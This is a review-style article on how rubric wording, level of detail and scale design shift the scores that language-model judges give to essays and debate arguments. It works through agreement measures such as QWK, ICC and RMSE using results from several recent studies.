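# How rubric wording and scale design change the scores language models give to essays and arguments

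## How a language model scores an essay, and how a shift in scores is measured

Automated essay scoring is the use of software to mark written work. The earliest systems predicted human raters' marks from features that engineers picked by hand, such as essay length or sentence complexity. Neural networks that learn their own features from marked essays followed in the 2010s. More recently, researchers have turned to large language models, general-purpose text generators that can score an essay after seeing a few marked examples or none. Uto (2026) reviews this history in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* and points out that smaller networks trained on plenty of marked essays still tend to perform better than large language models.

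Language models make scoring essays convenient. A teacher or researcher describes the marking in ordinary words, adds the essay and gets a number back. People also score arguments from online debates and essays by other language models this way, for instance to find out which of two models writes better. The model that assigns the scores is called the judge, and a model whose essays or arguments are scored is called a writer model. The drawback of this method is that two people who want the same marking but describe it differently may get different scores for the same essay.

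### The parts of a scoring prompt

The scoring prompt is the whole text that the judge receives. An invented but complete example:

```
You are an experienced examiner. Score the essay below for organization.
Essay task: Should schools ban mobile phones during lessons?
4 = clear order throughout, one point per paragraph
3 = mostly clear order, some paragraphs drift
2 = order hard to follow in places
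1 = no visible order
Marked example: (text of an essay). Score: 2
Essay to score: (text of the essay)
Explain your decision in two sentences, then give one whole number from 1 to 4.
```

The first line gives the instructions. The essay task is the question the student answered, which the essay-scoring literature calls a "prompt", a term easily confused with the scoring prompt. Organization is the criterion, the quality being assessed. Each line from 4 to 1 is a score level, a value on the scale with a description of what earns it. The criterion and these descriptions together form the rubric. The marked essay is a scored example, included for reference. The last line asks for reasoning and gives the range and step size of the scale. An analytic scheme would score several criteria separately, while a holistic scheme gives the whole essay one score.

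Published prompts include only some of these parts. For holistic scoring, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, used a short prompt with a sentence telling the model it was an expert grader, a scale from 1 to 6 and a step size. Their longer version added the full rubric, with phrases such as "clear and consistent mastery" for a 6. For arguments, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, used a prompt divided into headed blocks. It gave the issue under debate, the stance, the argument and a definition of one quality, such as clarity, followed by a question with the options 3 (high), 2 (medium), 1 (low) and "cannot judge". In one variant, they also asked the model for an explanation.

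The scoring procedure also includes the rules for turning a model's reply into a score. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues tested two models, and one of them, PaLM 2, returned no rating in about 23% of cases, mostly because of content policies, so any average of its scores covers fewer arguments. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) scored Brazilian exam essays on a scale with steps of 40 points, but some judges returned values between the steps. Sunkavalli moved each of these to the nearest permitted value and rounded midpoints down, so a 100 became an 80.

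### From the prompt to a number

A language model generates text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one. The choice depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the software picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable tokens more often. In the simplest setup, the score is the digit the model generates. Researchers use different temperatures. Kucia and colleagues used 0, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues 0.3, and Sunkavalli 0.7. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used 1 in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of general text rather than essays.

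Instead of picking one score token, one can average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to "3" and 0.45 to "4". The generated score at temperature 0 is 3, and the average is 3.45. If a reworded rubric reverses the two probabilities, the generated score jumps to 4, but the average rises only to 3.55. Averaging therefore measures small prompt effects on single essays more finely, but it requires access to the probabilities. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probabilities also depend on that reasoning, and a single average doesn't capture how they vary from one piece of reasoning to the next.

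A language model often gives the same essay different scores on repeated runs, even at temperature 0. Computers round numbers at every step of a calculation, so the order of the steps slightly affects the result. That order can change with the number of requests a provider processes together in a batch, which varies with the load on the server. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab that names this varying batch size as the main reason hosted models give different outputs for the same input. When "3" and "4" are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide the score. Engineers can remove the effect with calculation routines whose results do not depend on the batch, but these routines are slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) puts the average slowdown at about 34%.

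Some judges score more consistently than others. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) ran each judge three times at temperature 0 on essay answers from the Thai bar exam. It measured repeat agreement, the degree to which a judge gives the same score when an identical scoring prompt runs again, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Claude was almost perfectly consistent, with an alpha of 0.998, while Gemini reached 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro only 0.877. Asking for an explanation can also change a judge's consistency. In the older experiment by Mirzakhmedova and colleagues, it lowered PaLM 2's alpha from 0.98 or above to below 0.80 but made GPT-3.5 slightly more consistent.

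Averaging several runs reduces this variation. Sunkavalli found that one or two runs per essay were enough for a dependable score, and that most of the variation between runs came from the temperature setting. Averaging did not bring the scores meaningfully closer to the human marks, since it cannot correct for a model that scores too harshly on every run.

### The essay collections

Five collections of human-marked texts recur in this research.

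- ASAP 2.0 holds about 25,000 argumentative essays by US secondary students, who wrote them in response to source texts, as Crossley, Baffour and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality*, describe. Each essay has one holistic mark from 1 to 6.
- ELLIPSE holds 6,482 essays by English learners in US schools, with marks from 1 to 5 for overall proficiency and for six criteria such as cohesion and grammar. Its makers present it in Crossley, Tian and colleagues, *The English Language Learner Insight, Proficiency and Skills Evaluation (ELLIPSE) Corpus*.
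- DREsS, from Yoo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *DREsS*, has at its core 2,279 essays by undergraduates learning English in South Korea, with marks from 1 to 5 for content, organization and language. A further 6,515 essays come from older collections whose marks the team converted to the same scale.
- TOEFL11 holds about 12,000 essays from the TOEFL test of English, sorted into only three levels: low, medium and high.
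- The Dagstuhl argument-quality corpus holds 320 short arguments from online debates on 16 topics. Three experts rated each one from 1 to 3 on 15 aspects of quality.

ASAP 2.0 differs from the original ASAP collection of 2012, which has eight essay tasks with separate scales and remains in wide use.

### Four kinds of instability

When someone rewrites a rubric and scores the same essays again, part of any change in the scores may be random variation between runs. This variation can be large for single texts yet barely affect the total. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an unchanged judge on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended user requests rather than essays. A writer model's total moved by about a point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the individual requests. Comparing two scoring prompts therefore requires running each one repeatedly, so that the analyst can subtract this noise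 from the measured effect.

An offset is a shift in the average score, relative to human marks or to another scoring prompt. It can be very large without affecting the correlation with human marks. Sunkavalli had twelve judges score 977 Brazilian essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The average scores of the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points, yet every judge's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56. An offset this large changes who passes an exam. It matters much less when one judge scores two writer models to compare them, because the offset cancels if it is the same for both.

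Compression means that the model's scores occupy a narrower part of the scale than the human marks do. They therefore have a smaller standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. For grammar in ELLIPSE, Kucia and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.69 for the human marks, compared with 0.54 for the judge Llama 3.1 70B with a short prompt and 0.37 with the full rubric. Compression gives very good and very weak essays similar scores, even when the average matches the human average.

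Re-ranking is a change in the order of essays, or of the models that wrote them. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. Five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, but a marker gives them 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12. The mean and spread match the reference exactly, but the ranking is reversed. Subtracting a constant or stretching the scale cannot fix these scores, whereas a known offset is easy to correct.

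### What each measure detects

The mean signed error is the average difference between the judge's score and the human mark:

mean signed error = (1/n) × Σ (judge score − human mark)

Here n is the number of essays, and a negative value means the judge is harsher than the human raters. This measure detects only offsets, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the differences, averages them, and then takes the square root, so errors don't cancel. Its square equals the squared offset plus the variance of the differences. RMSE therefore grows with all four kinds of instability but does not distinguish between them.

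Rank correlation, usually Spearman's coefficient, compares only the order of the essays. It is 1 when two sets of scores put the essays in the same order and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. An offset doesn't change it, and compression lowers it only when the narrower scores produce ties, which are common on coarse scales. Random variation also lowers it, so a drop after a single run of a new prompt does not prove re-ranking. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation behaves in much the same way.

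Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is the standard measure in essay scoring:

QWK = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Oᵢⱼ is the share of essays with human mark i and judge score j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two sets of scores were paired at random. The weight makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point disagreement, so QWK compares the mean squared difference for the real pairs with that for random pairs. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

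The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes from the analysis of variance. Li and colleagues use its absolute-agreement form, which for single raters is

ICC = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + (k − 1) × MS_E + (k/n) × (MS_R − MS_E))

with k raters and n texts. MS_I captures how far the texts differ from one another, MS_R how far the raters differ in their average level, and MS_E the remaining disagreement. Because MS_R stands in the denominator, an offset between raters lowers the result. Li and colleagues prefer the ICC to Pearson correlation for this reason.

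To compare the measures, suppose four essays have human marks of 2, 3, 4 and 5. Under prompt A, the judge scores every essay one point too low. Under prompt B, it gives the same four scores but swaps those of the two middle essays. Under prompt C, its average matches the human average, but its scores are closer together than the human marks.

| | Scores | Mean signed error | Standard deviation | Rank correlation | QWK | ICC | RMSE |
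|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks | 2, 3, 4, 5 | | 1.12 | | | | |
| Prompt A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Prompt B | 1, 3, 2, 4 | −1 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 1.22 |
| Prompt C | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Under prompt A, the judge's score differs from the human mark by one point on every essay, so the mean squared difference is 1. Across all sixteen possible pairings of a human mark with a judge score, the mean squared difference is 3.5, so QWK is 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71. Prompt B has the same offset and spread as prompt A, and only the correlation shows that the order has changed. Prompts A and C have almost the same QWK, although prompt A puts the essays in exactly the right order and prompt C gives the two best essays the same score.

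Uto uses an approximation that makes the mixture inside QWK visible:

QWK ≈ r × 2·s_J·s_H / (s_J² + s_H² + (m_J − m_H)²)

Here r is the Pearson correlation, and s and m are the standard deviations and means of the judge and human scores. The fraction equals 1 when the means and spreads match, and falls below 1 with any offset or compression. For prompt A it is 2.5/3.5, again 0.71. An offset lowers QWK less when the essays' marks are more spread out. If the human marks had been 2, 4, 6 and 8, with the judge again one point below each, QWK would have been 0.91. This makes QWK values from different essay collections hard to compare.

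Uto's formula helps interpret published results. On ASAP 2.0, Kucia and colleagues found that the full rubric raised the QWK of Llama 3.1 70B from 0.53 to 0.60. The offset shrank from −0.39 to −0.05, and the standard deviation of the scores rose from 0.72 to 0.91, closer to the 1.01 of the human marks. Solving the formula for r gives roughly 0.62 for the short prompt and 0.61 for the full rubric. These estimates come from rounded figures, but they suggest that the rubric corrected the level and spread of the scores and did little or nothing to improve the order of the essays. It would therefore have helped a good deal with applying a pass mark, but hardly at all with ranking writer models.

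### Human marks as a reference

Nearly all of these measures treat the human mark as correct, but human raters disagree with one another. Uto calculated how well two raters agree on the same essays. Their QWK averages 0.754 over the eight essay tasks in the original ASAP collection, ranging from 0.63 to 0.85, and 0.501 over the six criteria in ELLIPSE.

Uto also calculates how this noise limits a judge's measured agreement with human raters. Uto treats each human mark as the essay's true score plus a random error, and uses the average of two raters as the reference. The reliability of that reference is the share of its variance that comes from true scores. A judge that gave every essay its true score would correlate with the reference at the square root of the reliability, about 0.93 on ASAP and 0.82 on ELLIPSE. A judge with errors as large as one human rater's would reach a QWK of about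 0.81 on ASAP and 0.58 on ELLIPSE. A QWK of 0.6 is therefore poor on the original ASAP essays but better than a single human rater on ELLIPSE. The calculation assumes that raters err independently. If they share a bias, averaging does not remove it, and the true limit may be lower.

To produce the ELLIPSE reference marks, Crossley and colleagues trained 26 raters, had at least two of them mark every essay, and asked them to discuss any pair of marks more than a point apart. A statistical analysis still found 13 distinct levels of severity among the raters. The team then removed 2,408 of the original 8,890 essays because their scores were too inconsistent. Humans marked the remaining essays more consistently, so a language model judge may do worse on an unfiltered set.

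In other collections, agreement between human raters is lower or unknown. A single instructor marked each essay in the newly collected part of DREsS, so Yoo and colleagues could not measure agreement. For the Dagstuhl arguments, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report an alpha of only 0.40 among the three experts, even though the corpus makers had selected them from a pool of seven for their agreement in a pilot study. Alpha was 0.37 among students who rated the same arguments with simplified definitions, and 0.25 when the students' and experts' ratings were combined. When human ratings agree this little, a model's low correlation with them may reflect poor scoring by the model, unreliable human ratings, or a different but defensible idea of a good argument.

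This kind of noise affects some measures more than others. Random errors by human raters lower correlations and QWK however many essays there are, but they average out in the mean signed error. Leniency shared by the raters does not average out, so it shifts the mean signed error directly. Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar a full point below the human marks on ELLIPSE. The model may have been too strict, or the raters may have forgiven errors that the rubric penalizes. Kucia and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, that the raters were lenient as long as the meaning was clear. Comparing two scoring prompts on the same essays avoids part of this problem, because the difference between their scores can be measured without human marks. Human marks are still needed to decide which prompt is better.

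## The wording and detail of the rubric

How to interpret a change in scores depends on why the rubric was reworded. Suppose a teacher changes the top score level for organization from "clear order throughout, one point per paragraph" to "clearly ordered from start to finish, with a single point in each paragraph". The requirement is the same, so the scores should be too. If they differ by more than the usual variation between runs, the model's scoring is unstable.

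If a teacher shortens a rubric's description of good organization to "excellent", or expands it into a paragraph about topic sentences and transitions, the judge has less or more information about what the teacher wants, and a change in the scores may be an improvement. Replacing the description with "holds the reader's attention to the end" changes what counts as good organization. The same essay can deserve a 4 under one description and a 2 under the other, so a judge that always gave it the same score under both would be making a mistake.

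Paraphrasing a rubric is the only edit that tests score stability alone. Real edits are harder to classify, because a paraphrase often changes the requirement slightly, and extra detail often changes the definition of quality.

### Paraphrasing the rubric

*The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs* (Pol and Xie, 2025) is the most direct experiment on essays, but it used only ten. They were expert-marked essays from the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which the College Board publishes with its rubric. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each essay with the original rubric and with two rewritten versions, one in affirming language and one that emphasized deficits. With the affirming version, average scores rose by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 6. With the deficit-oriented version, they were 1.2 points below the human marks. The original wording gave the most exact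 matches with the human scores, about 74%.

The effect also depended on the judge. Under the negative wording, Gemini lowered the scores of mid-range essays (human marks of 3 or 4) about four times as often as GPT-4o did, so no single correction would suit both judges.

Ten essays are too few to establish how large these shifts are. The deficit-oriented version is also a doubtful paraphrase. In an invented example, "earns the point for a defensible thesis" and "loses the point if the thesis is not defensible" express the same rule. But when a thesis is borderline, the first wording leads the reader to look for merit and the second for a fault. Pol and Xie checked their rewrites with SBERT, a neural network that converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They required a similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 is the maximum.

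A larger study, of text other than essays, suggests that two prompts can pass this check and still produce different scores. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, prepared five wordings of each judge prompt for tasks such as rating dialogue replies, factual answers and summaries. Human annotators rated the wordings as largely equivalent, and their average SBERT similarity was 0.93. Yet agreement between the resulting scores ranged from 0 to 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure like QWK. More similar wordings did not produce closer agreement, but the similarities all lay between 0.92 and 0.95, too narrow a range to prove that similarity is irrelevant.

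Subasic and colleagues also measured how well scores agreed when the prompt was not reworded. At a temperature close to 0, five runs of the same prompt agreed at 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two sets of scores. Across the five wordings, agreement averaged 0.40 over the judges and tasks they list, though their text also gives a lower figure of 0.24. Human annotators given the same varied wordings reached 0.80. At a temperature of 0.7, however, runs of the same prompt agreed at only 0.39, so sampling at that temperature may produce about as much variation by chance as rewording does.

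For some purposes, these kappa values overstate the problem. Fleiss' kappa treats scores as unordered categories, so a 7 and an 8 on a ten-point scale count as much disagreement as a 1 and a 10. A rewording that raised every score by a point would sharply lower kappa without changing the ranking. Subasic and colleagues also compared the wordings by correlation on three data sets, and the best one beat the original by at most 0.02. Some of the instability may therefore come from scores shifting up or down together. Such shifts can't explain all of it, because in some settings the rewording reversed the ranking of the models being evaluated.

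The judges were more consistent across wordings when the question had a fairly definite answer. Agreement was 0.69 when they judged whether an answer followed from its evidence, but 0.28 when they judged the general quality of open-ended replies. Essay scoring looks more like the second task, though it may not be equally sensitive to wording.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested paraphrasing on a larger number of essays, using the rubrics of ASAP 2.0 and DREsS with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the sample criterion, "crystal clear and completely logical" becomes "distinct clarity and flawless reasoning" at the top of the scale, and "confusing and impossible to follow" becomes "incoherent" at the bottom. A strict reader might still find "flawless" more demanding than "completely logical". The QWK of ordinary scoring methods fluctuated with the wording,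 by different amounts in different collections. The drastic falls that Hong and colleagues describe came from reversing the order of the rubric, not from paraphrasing it.

Hong and colleagues' own method, RULERS, held steady under both changes. A language model first converts the rubric into a fixed checklist of 20 items. The judge then marks each item 0, 1 or 2 and quotes evidence from the essay, and a statistical model fitted to 200 human-marked texts converts the results into a score. This last step may explain the stability better than the checklist does, because it pulls the scores towards the human distribution whatever the wording, and the comparison methods lacked it. Removing it reduced QWK on ASAP 2.0 from 0.73 to 0.26, whereas keeping it but letting the judge interpret the ordinary rubric afresh each time reduced QWK only to 0.70.

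### Criterion names or the full rubric text

Kucia and colleagues varied the amount of detail on a much larger scale. They used five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to score nearly 40,000 essays from three collections. Three of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and two were OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. The researchers ran each model once with a short prompt and once with the full rubric.

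The short prompt for ELLIPSE and DREsS gave the names of the criteria and a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), but the short prompt for ASAP 2.0 gave only the scale. The full rubric for ELLIPSE added a paragraph for each of five levels on each of six criteria.

| Essays | Judge | QWK, short prompt | QWK, full rubric | Offset, short prompt | Offset, full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (holistic) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.533 | 0.601 | −0.39 | −0.05 |
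| | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.496 | 0.592 | −0.62 | −0.34 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.373 | 0.463 | −0.66 | −0.44 |
| | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.117 | 0.299 | −1.47 | −0.68 |
| | GPT-OSS 20B | 0.137 | 0.261 | −1.45 | −1.11 |
| ELLIPSE (six criteria) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.321 | 0.235 | −0.66 | −0.83 |
| | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.201 | 0.214 | −1.06 | −1.04 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.184 | 0.173 | −1.04 | −1.16 |
| | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.070 | 0.100 | −1.57 | −1.49 |
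| | GPT-OSS 20B | 0.078 | 0.078 | −1.39 | −1.27 |
| DREsS (three criteria) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.414 | 0.394 | −0.19 | −0.34 |
| | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.371 | 0.342 | −0.39 | −0.60 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.267 | 0.216 | −0.64 | −0.85 |
| | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.091 | 0.074 | −1.33 | −1.49 |
| | GPT-OSS 20B | 0.123 | 0.100 | −1.11 | −1.29 |

On ASAP 2.0, the full rubric raised the QWK of all five judges and brought their average scores closer to the human marks. On DREsS, it lowered the QWK of all five and made each judge 0.15 to 0.21 points harsher. Kucia and colleagues conclude that short prompts generally work better for analytic scoring.

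The evidence from ELLIPSE against the full rubric is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because it comes mainly from one judge. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with the full rubric and the 8B model slightly worse, but the 405B model and GPT-OSS 120B improved a little, and GPT-OSS 20B did not change. However, Llama 3.1 70B is the judge that agrees best with the human raters.

The prompt also affects which judge looks better. GPT-OSS 20B agrees with human raters on ASAP 2.0 slightly more than the 120B model does when both use the short prompt, but less when both use the full rubric. Their ranking on ELLIPSE also reverses with the prompt. Both models score so far below the human marks that few people would choose either without a correction, which Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating from a small set of human-marked essays. Still, anyone who picks a judge by testing it on marked essays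 should test it with the scoring prompt they intend to use.

### What the extra text changed

Kucia and colleagues report the offset and standard deviation for every criterion for Llama 3.1 70B, so Uto's formula again gives a rough estimate of the correlation, separate from level and spread. Each pair of values in the table shows the result for the short prompt first and the full rubric second. The last column shows the estimated correlation.

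| Essays | Criterion | QWK | Offset | Standard deviation | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | Cohesion | 0.57 → 0.41 | −0.12 → −0.55 | 0.56 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.59 |
| | Syntax | 0.41 → 0.27 | −0.48 → −0.73 | 0.56 → 0.50 | 0.55 → 0.49 |
| | Vocabulary | 0.28 → 0.24 | −0.55 → −0.67 | 0.47 → 0.41 | 0.44 → 0.47 |
| | Phraseology | 0.25 → 0.13 | −0.74 → −1.07 | 0.49 → 0.39 | 0.47 → 0.44 |
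| | Conventions | 0.22 → 0.20 | −1.05 → −1.03 | 0.60 → 0.48 | 0.52 → 0.54 |
| | Grammar | 0.20 → 0.16 | −1.04 → −0.95 | 0.54 → 0.37 | 0.50 → 0.48 |
| DREsS | Language | 0.46 → 0.41 | −0.50 → −0.62 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.56 → 0.56 |
| | Organization | 0.39 → 0.36 | −0.24 → −0.40 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
| | Content | 0.39 → 0.41 | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.42 → 0.43 |

Cohesion shows the pattern most clearly. Its QWK fell from 0.57 to 0.41 because the judge became almost half a point harsher, but the estimated correlation did not fall. Over the six ELLIPSE criteria, the estimated correlation averages 0.51 with the short prompt and 0.50 with the full rubric, and only syntax lost more than 0.03. The estimates come from rounded figures averaged over two parts of each collection, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are not meaningful.

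The full rubric thus seems to have changed the level and spread of the scores on all three datasets. The change happened to bring the scores closer to the human marks on ASAP 2.0, but mostly took them further away on ELLIPSE and DREsS.

The two prompts could still put the essays in different orders, even though their scores correlate equally well with the human marks, because each prompt could rank different essays wrongly. The correlations with the human marks are only about 0.5, so the two sets of scores could differ considerably from each other. Checking this would require correlating the two prompts' scores directly.

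On ASAP 2.0, exact agreement between Llama 3.1 70B and the human marks rose from 17.4% with the short prompt to 47.1% with the full rubric. Part of this gain may come from the judge keeping to the scale rather than from better judgment. With the short prompt, some of its scores must have fallen between the permitted values, even though the prompt specified steps of one point. The average absolute error was 0.73 points. If all the scores had been whole numbers, it would have been at least 0.83, because 82.6% of the scores differed from the human marks and each difference would have been at least one point.

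The contrast between holistic and analytic scoring is also confounded by differences in the collections' writers, raters and scales, and in the content of the short prompts. A model asked to score "grammar" can use a widely shared idea of good grammar. The short ASAP 2.0 prompt named no quality, so the full rubric had more to add. Since ELLIPSE also has overall marks, researchers could separate these influences by testing short and full rubrics for both overall and analytic marks on the same essays.

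### Full, simplified and absent rubrics

Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, added a shortened rubric to the comparison. The judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B, all small or older models by current standards. They scored all 12,100 TOEFL11 essays with the original 375-word rubric, with a 78-word summary of it and with no rubric. In the summary, a top essay has "strong examples, smooth flow, and excellent language use". Without a rubric, the prompt contained only an instruction to rate the essay from 0 to 5.

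Three of the four models agreed better with the human raters when they had a rubric, but the full rubric helped little more than the summary. For Claude and Llama, it raised QWK by less than 0.01 over the summary, a difference that was statistically significant only because the collection is so large. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference was not significant. Yoshida puts overall agreement at around 0.6. The summary also kept prompts shorter. Claude's averaged about 530 tokens without a rubric, 670 with the summary and 1,080 with the full text.

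Gemini 1.5 Flash's QWK, however, fell as the rubric grew more detailed. The distribution of its scores shows that it marked more generously with each addition, which moved its scores away from the human ratings. On DREsS, Kucia and colleagues' judges instead became harsher with the full text, so adding detail does not consistently raise or lower scores.

Yoshida's conversion of the scores may magnify such a shift. To match the three levels of TOEFL11, Yoshida counted scores above 3 as high, 3 as medium and anything lower as low. Moving from 3 to 4 therefore changes an essay's category, but moving from 4 to 5 does not. If a judge gives many 3s, scoring slightly more generously can move many essays from medium to high. Gemini's lower QWK therefore shows that its scores fit these categories less well, but not necessarily that it ranked the essays worse.

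As printed, the common part of Yoshida's prompt refers to "the rubric below" and to rating samples by experts. If that sentence stayed in the version without a rubric, the judge had an instruction that referred to missing material, and the study may somewhat overstate the benefit of having a rubric.

Yoshida's result agrees with what Kucia and colleagues found on ASAP 2.0. Both involve one overall score, and both show that a rubric usually helps. Yoshida's result also suggests that a short description provides nearly all of the benefit. It is unclear whether this holds when a model scores six criteria at once, because Kucia and colleagues did not test descriptions of a length between bare criterion names and full paragraphs.

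### Why a longer rubric might lower agreement

Kucia and colleagues suggest that "contextual interference" could plausibly explain their analytic results, though they did not test this. Long descriptions of several criteria give the judge many requirements at once, so it may apply them less consistently and default to strict scoring.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. It used three essay tasks from the original ASAP collection, with separate human marks for four or five criteria. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored the criteria either all in one request or each in a separate request. The study measured agreement with the human marks using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on pairs of essays.

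If criteria interfere with one another, scoring each criterion in a separate request should produce better rankings. For Llama, separate requests were significantly better in 11 of 13 comparisons, though the average gain across all 13 was only about 0.03. For GPT-4o, they were significantly better in six comparisons and significantly worse in four, and the average difference was close to zero. Some kind of interference therefore seems real for Llama, the judge with the largest loss in Kucia and colleagues' experiment, but it is not a general property of language model judges.

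Even for Llama, the amount of text may not be the cause. Huynh and colleagues favour confirmation bias as the explanation, in which an early low score on one criterion lowers the scores that follow. That could also happen with bare criterion names. A judge's scores on every criterion might also reflect a single overall impression. This is compatible with *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026), which found that artificially strengthening one criterion inside 25 small models changed the essay score about as much as strengthening another.

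Interference is also a poor explanation for most of the fall in QWK. It should make the judge worse at telling good work from bad, but the estimates for Llama 3.1 70B show little decline in how well it ranked the essays. Most of the fall came from harsher or more tightly bunched scores. To attribute this to interference, one would have to show that an overloaded judge becomes stricter without ranking essays less well. A cleaner experiment would score a single criterion per request, once with its name and once with its full description. If the longer text still lowered agreement, the other criteria could not be the cause.

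Prompt length is another possible explanation. Yoshida cites research in which long inputs weakened some models' reasoning or adherence to instructions, and suggests that this may have happened with Gemini 1.5 Flash. But the increase was modest, from an average of 640 tokens for Gemini with the summary to about 1,000 with the full prompt, and similar prompts did no harm to the other three judges. On ASAP 2.0, an extensive rubric helped all five judges. Gemini's scores also moved in one direction, whereas one would expect confusion to scatter them. Padding the short prompt with irrelevant text to match the length of the full one would test this explanation, which remains conjecture until someone does so.

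Huynh and colleagues suggest that a rubric's complexity may matter more than its length. The holistic rubric for one of their three essay tasks requires many interdependent decisions, and GPT-4o's rank correlation with human raters on that task was 0.44, compared with 0.70 and 0.63 on the two tasks with simpler rubrics. But the tasks also differ in their essays and raters, so the comparison cannot isolate the rubric's effect.

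A simpler explanation fits the numbers better. A full rubric gives the judge a written standard that human raters do not always apply as written. If the rubric is stricter than the raters' habits, a judge that follows it will score too low, and if it is more forgiving than the judge's own habits, the scores will rise. This would explain why the level and spread of the scores moved while the order barely changed, and why the direction differed between collections. The phrases that Kucia and colleagues quote from the DREsS rubric, such as "sophisticated control", describe excellent writing, and an ordinary student essay looks weak by comparison. Pol and Xie's finding that severe language lowered the scores is consistent with this explanation.

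This account is also conjecture, and it fits poorly with the grammar scores on ELLIPSE, where the full rubric made Llama 3.1 70B slightly less harsh. Testing it would require rubrics of equal length whose descriptions differ only in how demanding they are.

### Different definitions of quality

Some edits to a rubric change what counts as good writing, so a different ranking is correct. For example, in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three undergraduates in Korean language and literature used a 100-point rubric to mark six student essays and 24 essays by four language models. The models' essays had higher totals overall, but the students' average was the highest or tied for highest in some respects.

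With results like these, the winning essay depends on how the criteria are weighted. Suppose a model's essay gets 9 out of 10 for organization and 5 for ideas, and a student's essay gets 6 and 9. The model's essay wins by 7.8 to 6.9 if organization counts for 70% of the total, but the student's wins by 7.5 to 7.0 if the two criteria count equally. A judge prompted for only an overall score applies its own weights, and rewording the prompt may change them without anyone noticing.

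The definition of quality is even more open for arguments, because people may argue to persuade an audience, settle a dispute or find out what is true. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues used a taxonomy that Wachsmuth and colleagues had compiled from a survey of research on argumentation. Its 15 dimensions are overall quality, three main aspects and the 11 components of those aspects.

| Aspect | What it requires | Components |
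|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Believable and relevant premises that suffice for the conclusion | Local acceptability, local relevance, local sufficiency |
| Effectiveness | The power to persuade the audience | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Reasonableness | A contribution to the wider debate that the audience can accept | Global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency |

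"Local" refers to the argument's own premises and conclusion, and "global" to its place in the debate. Global sufficiency, for instance, means that the argument rebuts enough of the counterarguments.

An argument can be strong on one of these aspects and weak on another. A mother who describes how her daughter cried every evening until the school banned phones may persuade many parents, but one case is not enough to support a general ban. A careful summary of evidence that phones distract pupils may be cogent but leave out the pupils who need a phone for medical reasons, which makes it less reasonable. A scoring prompt that stresses evidence should therefore produce a different ranking of these two arguments from one that stresses persuasion.

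The experts' low agreement on the Dagstuhl arguments also varied by dimension. Alpha was 0.45 for reasonableness, 0.38 for cogency, 0.33 for effectiveness, and only 0.17 for appropriateness and global sufficiency. A judge has no single human standard to match here, so the choice of definition matters more.

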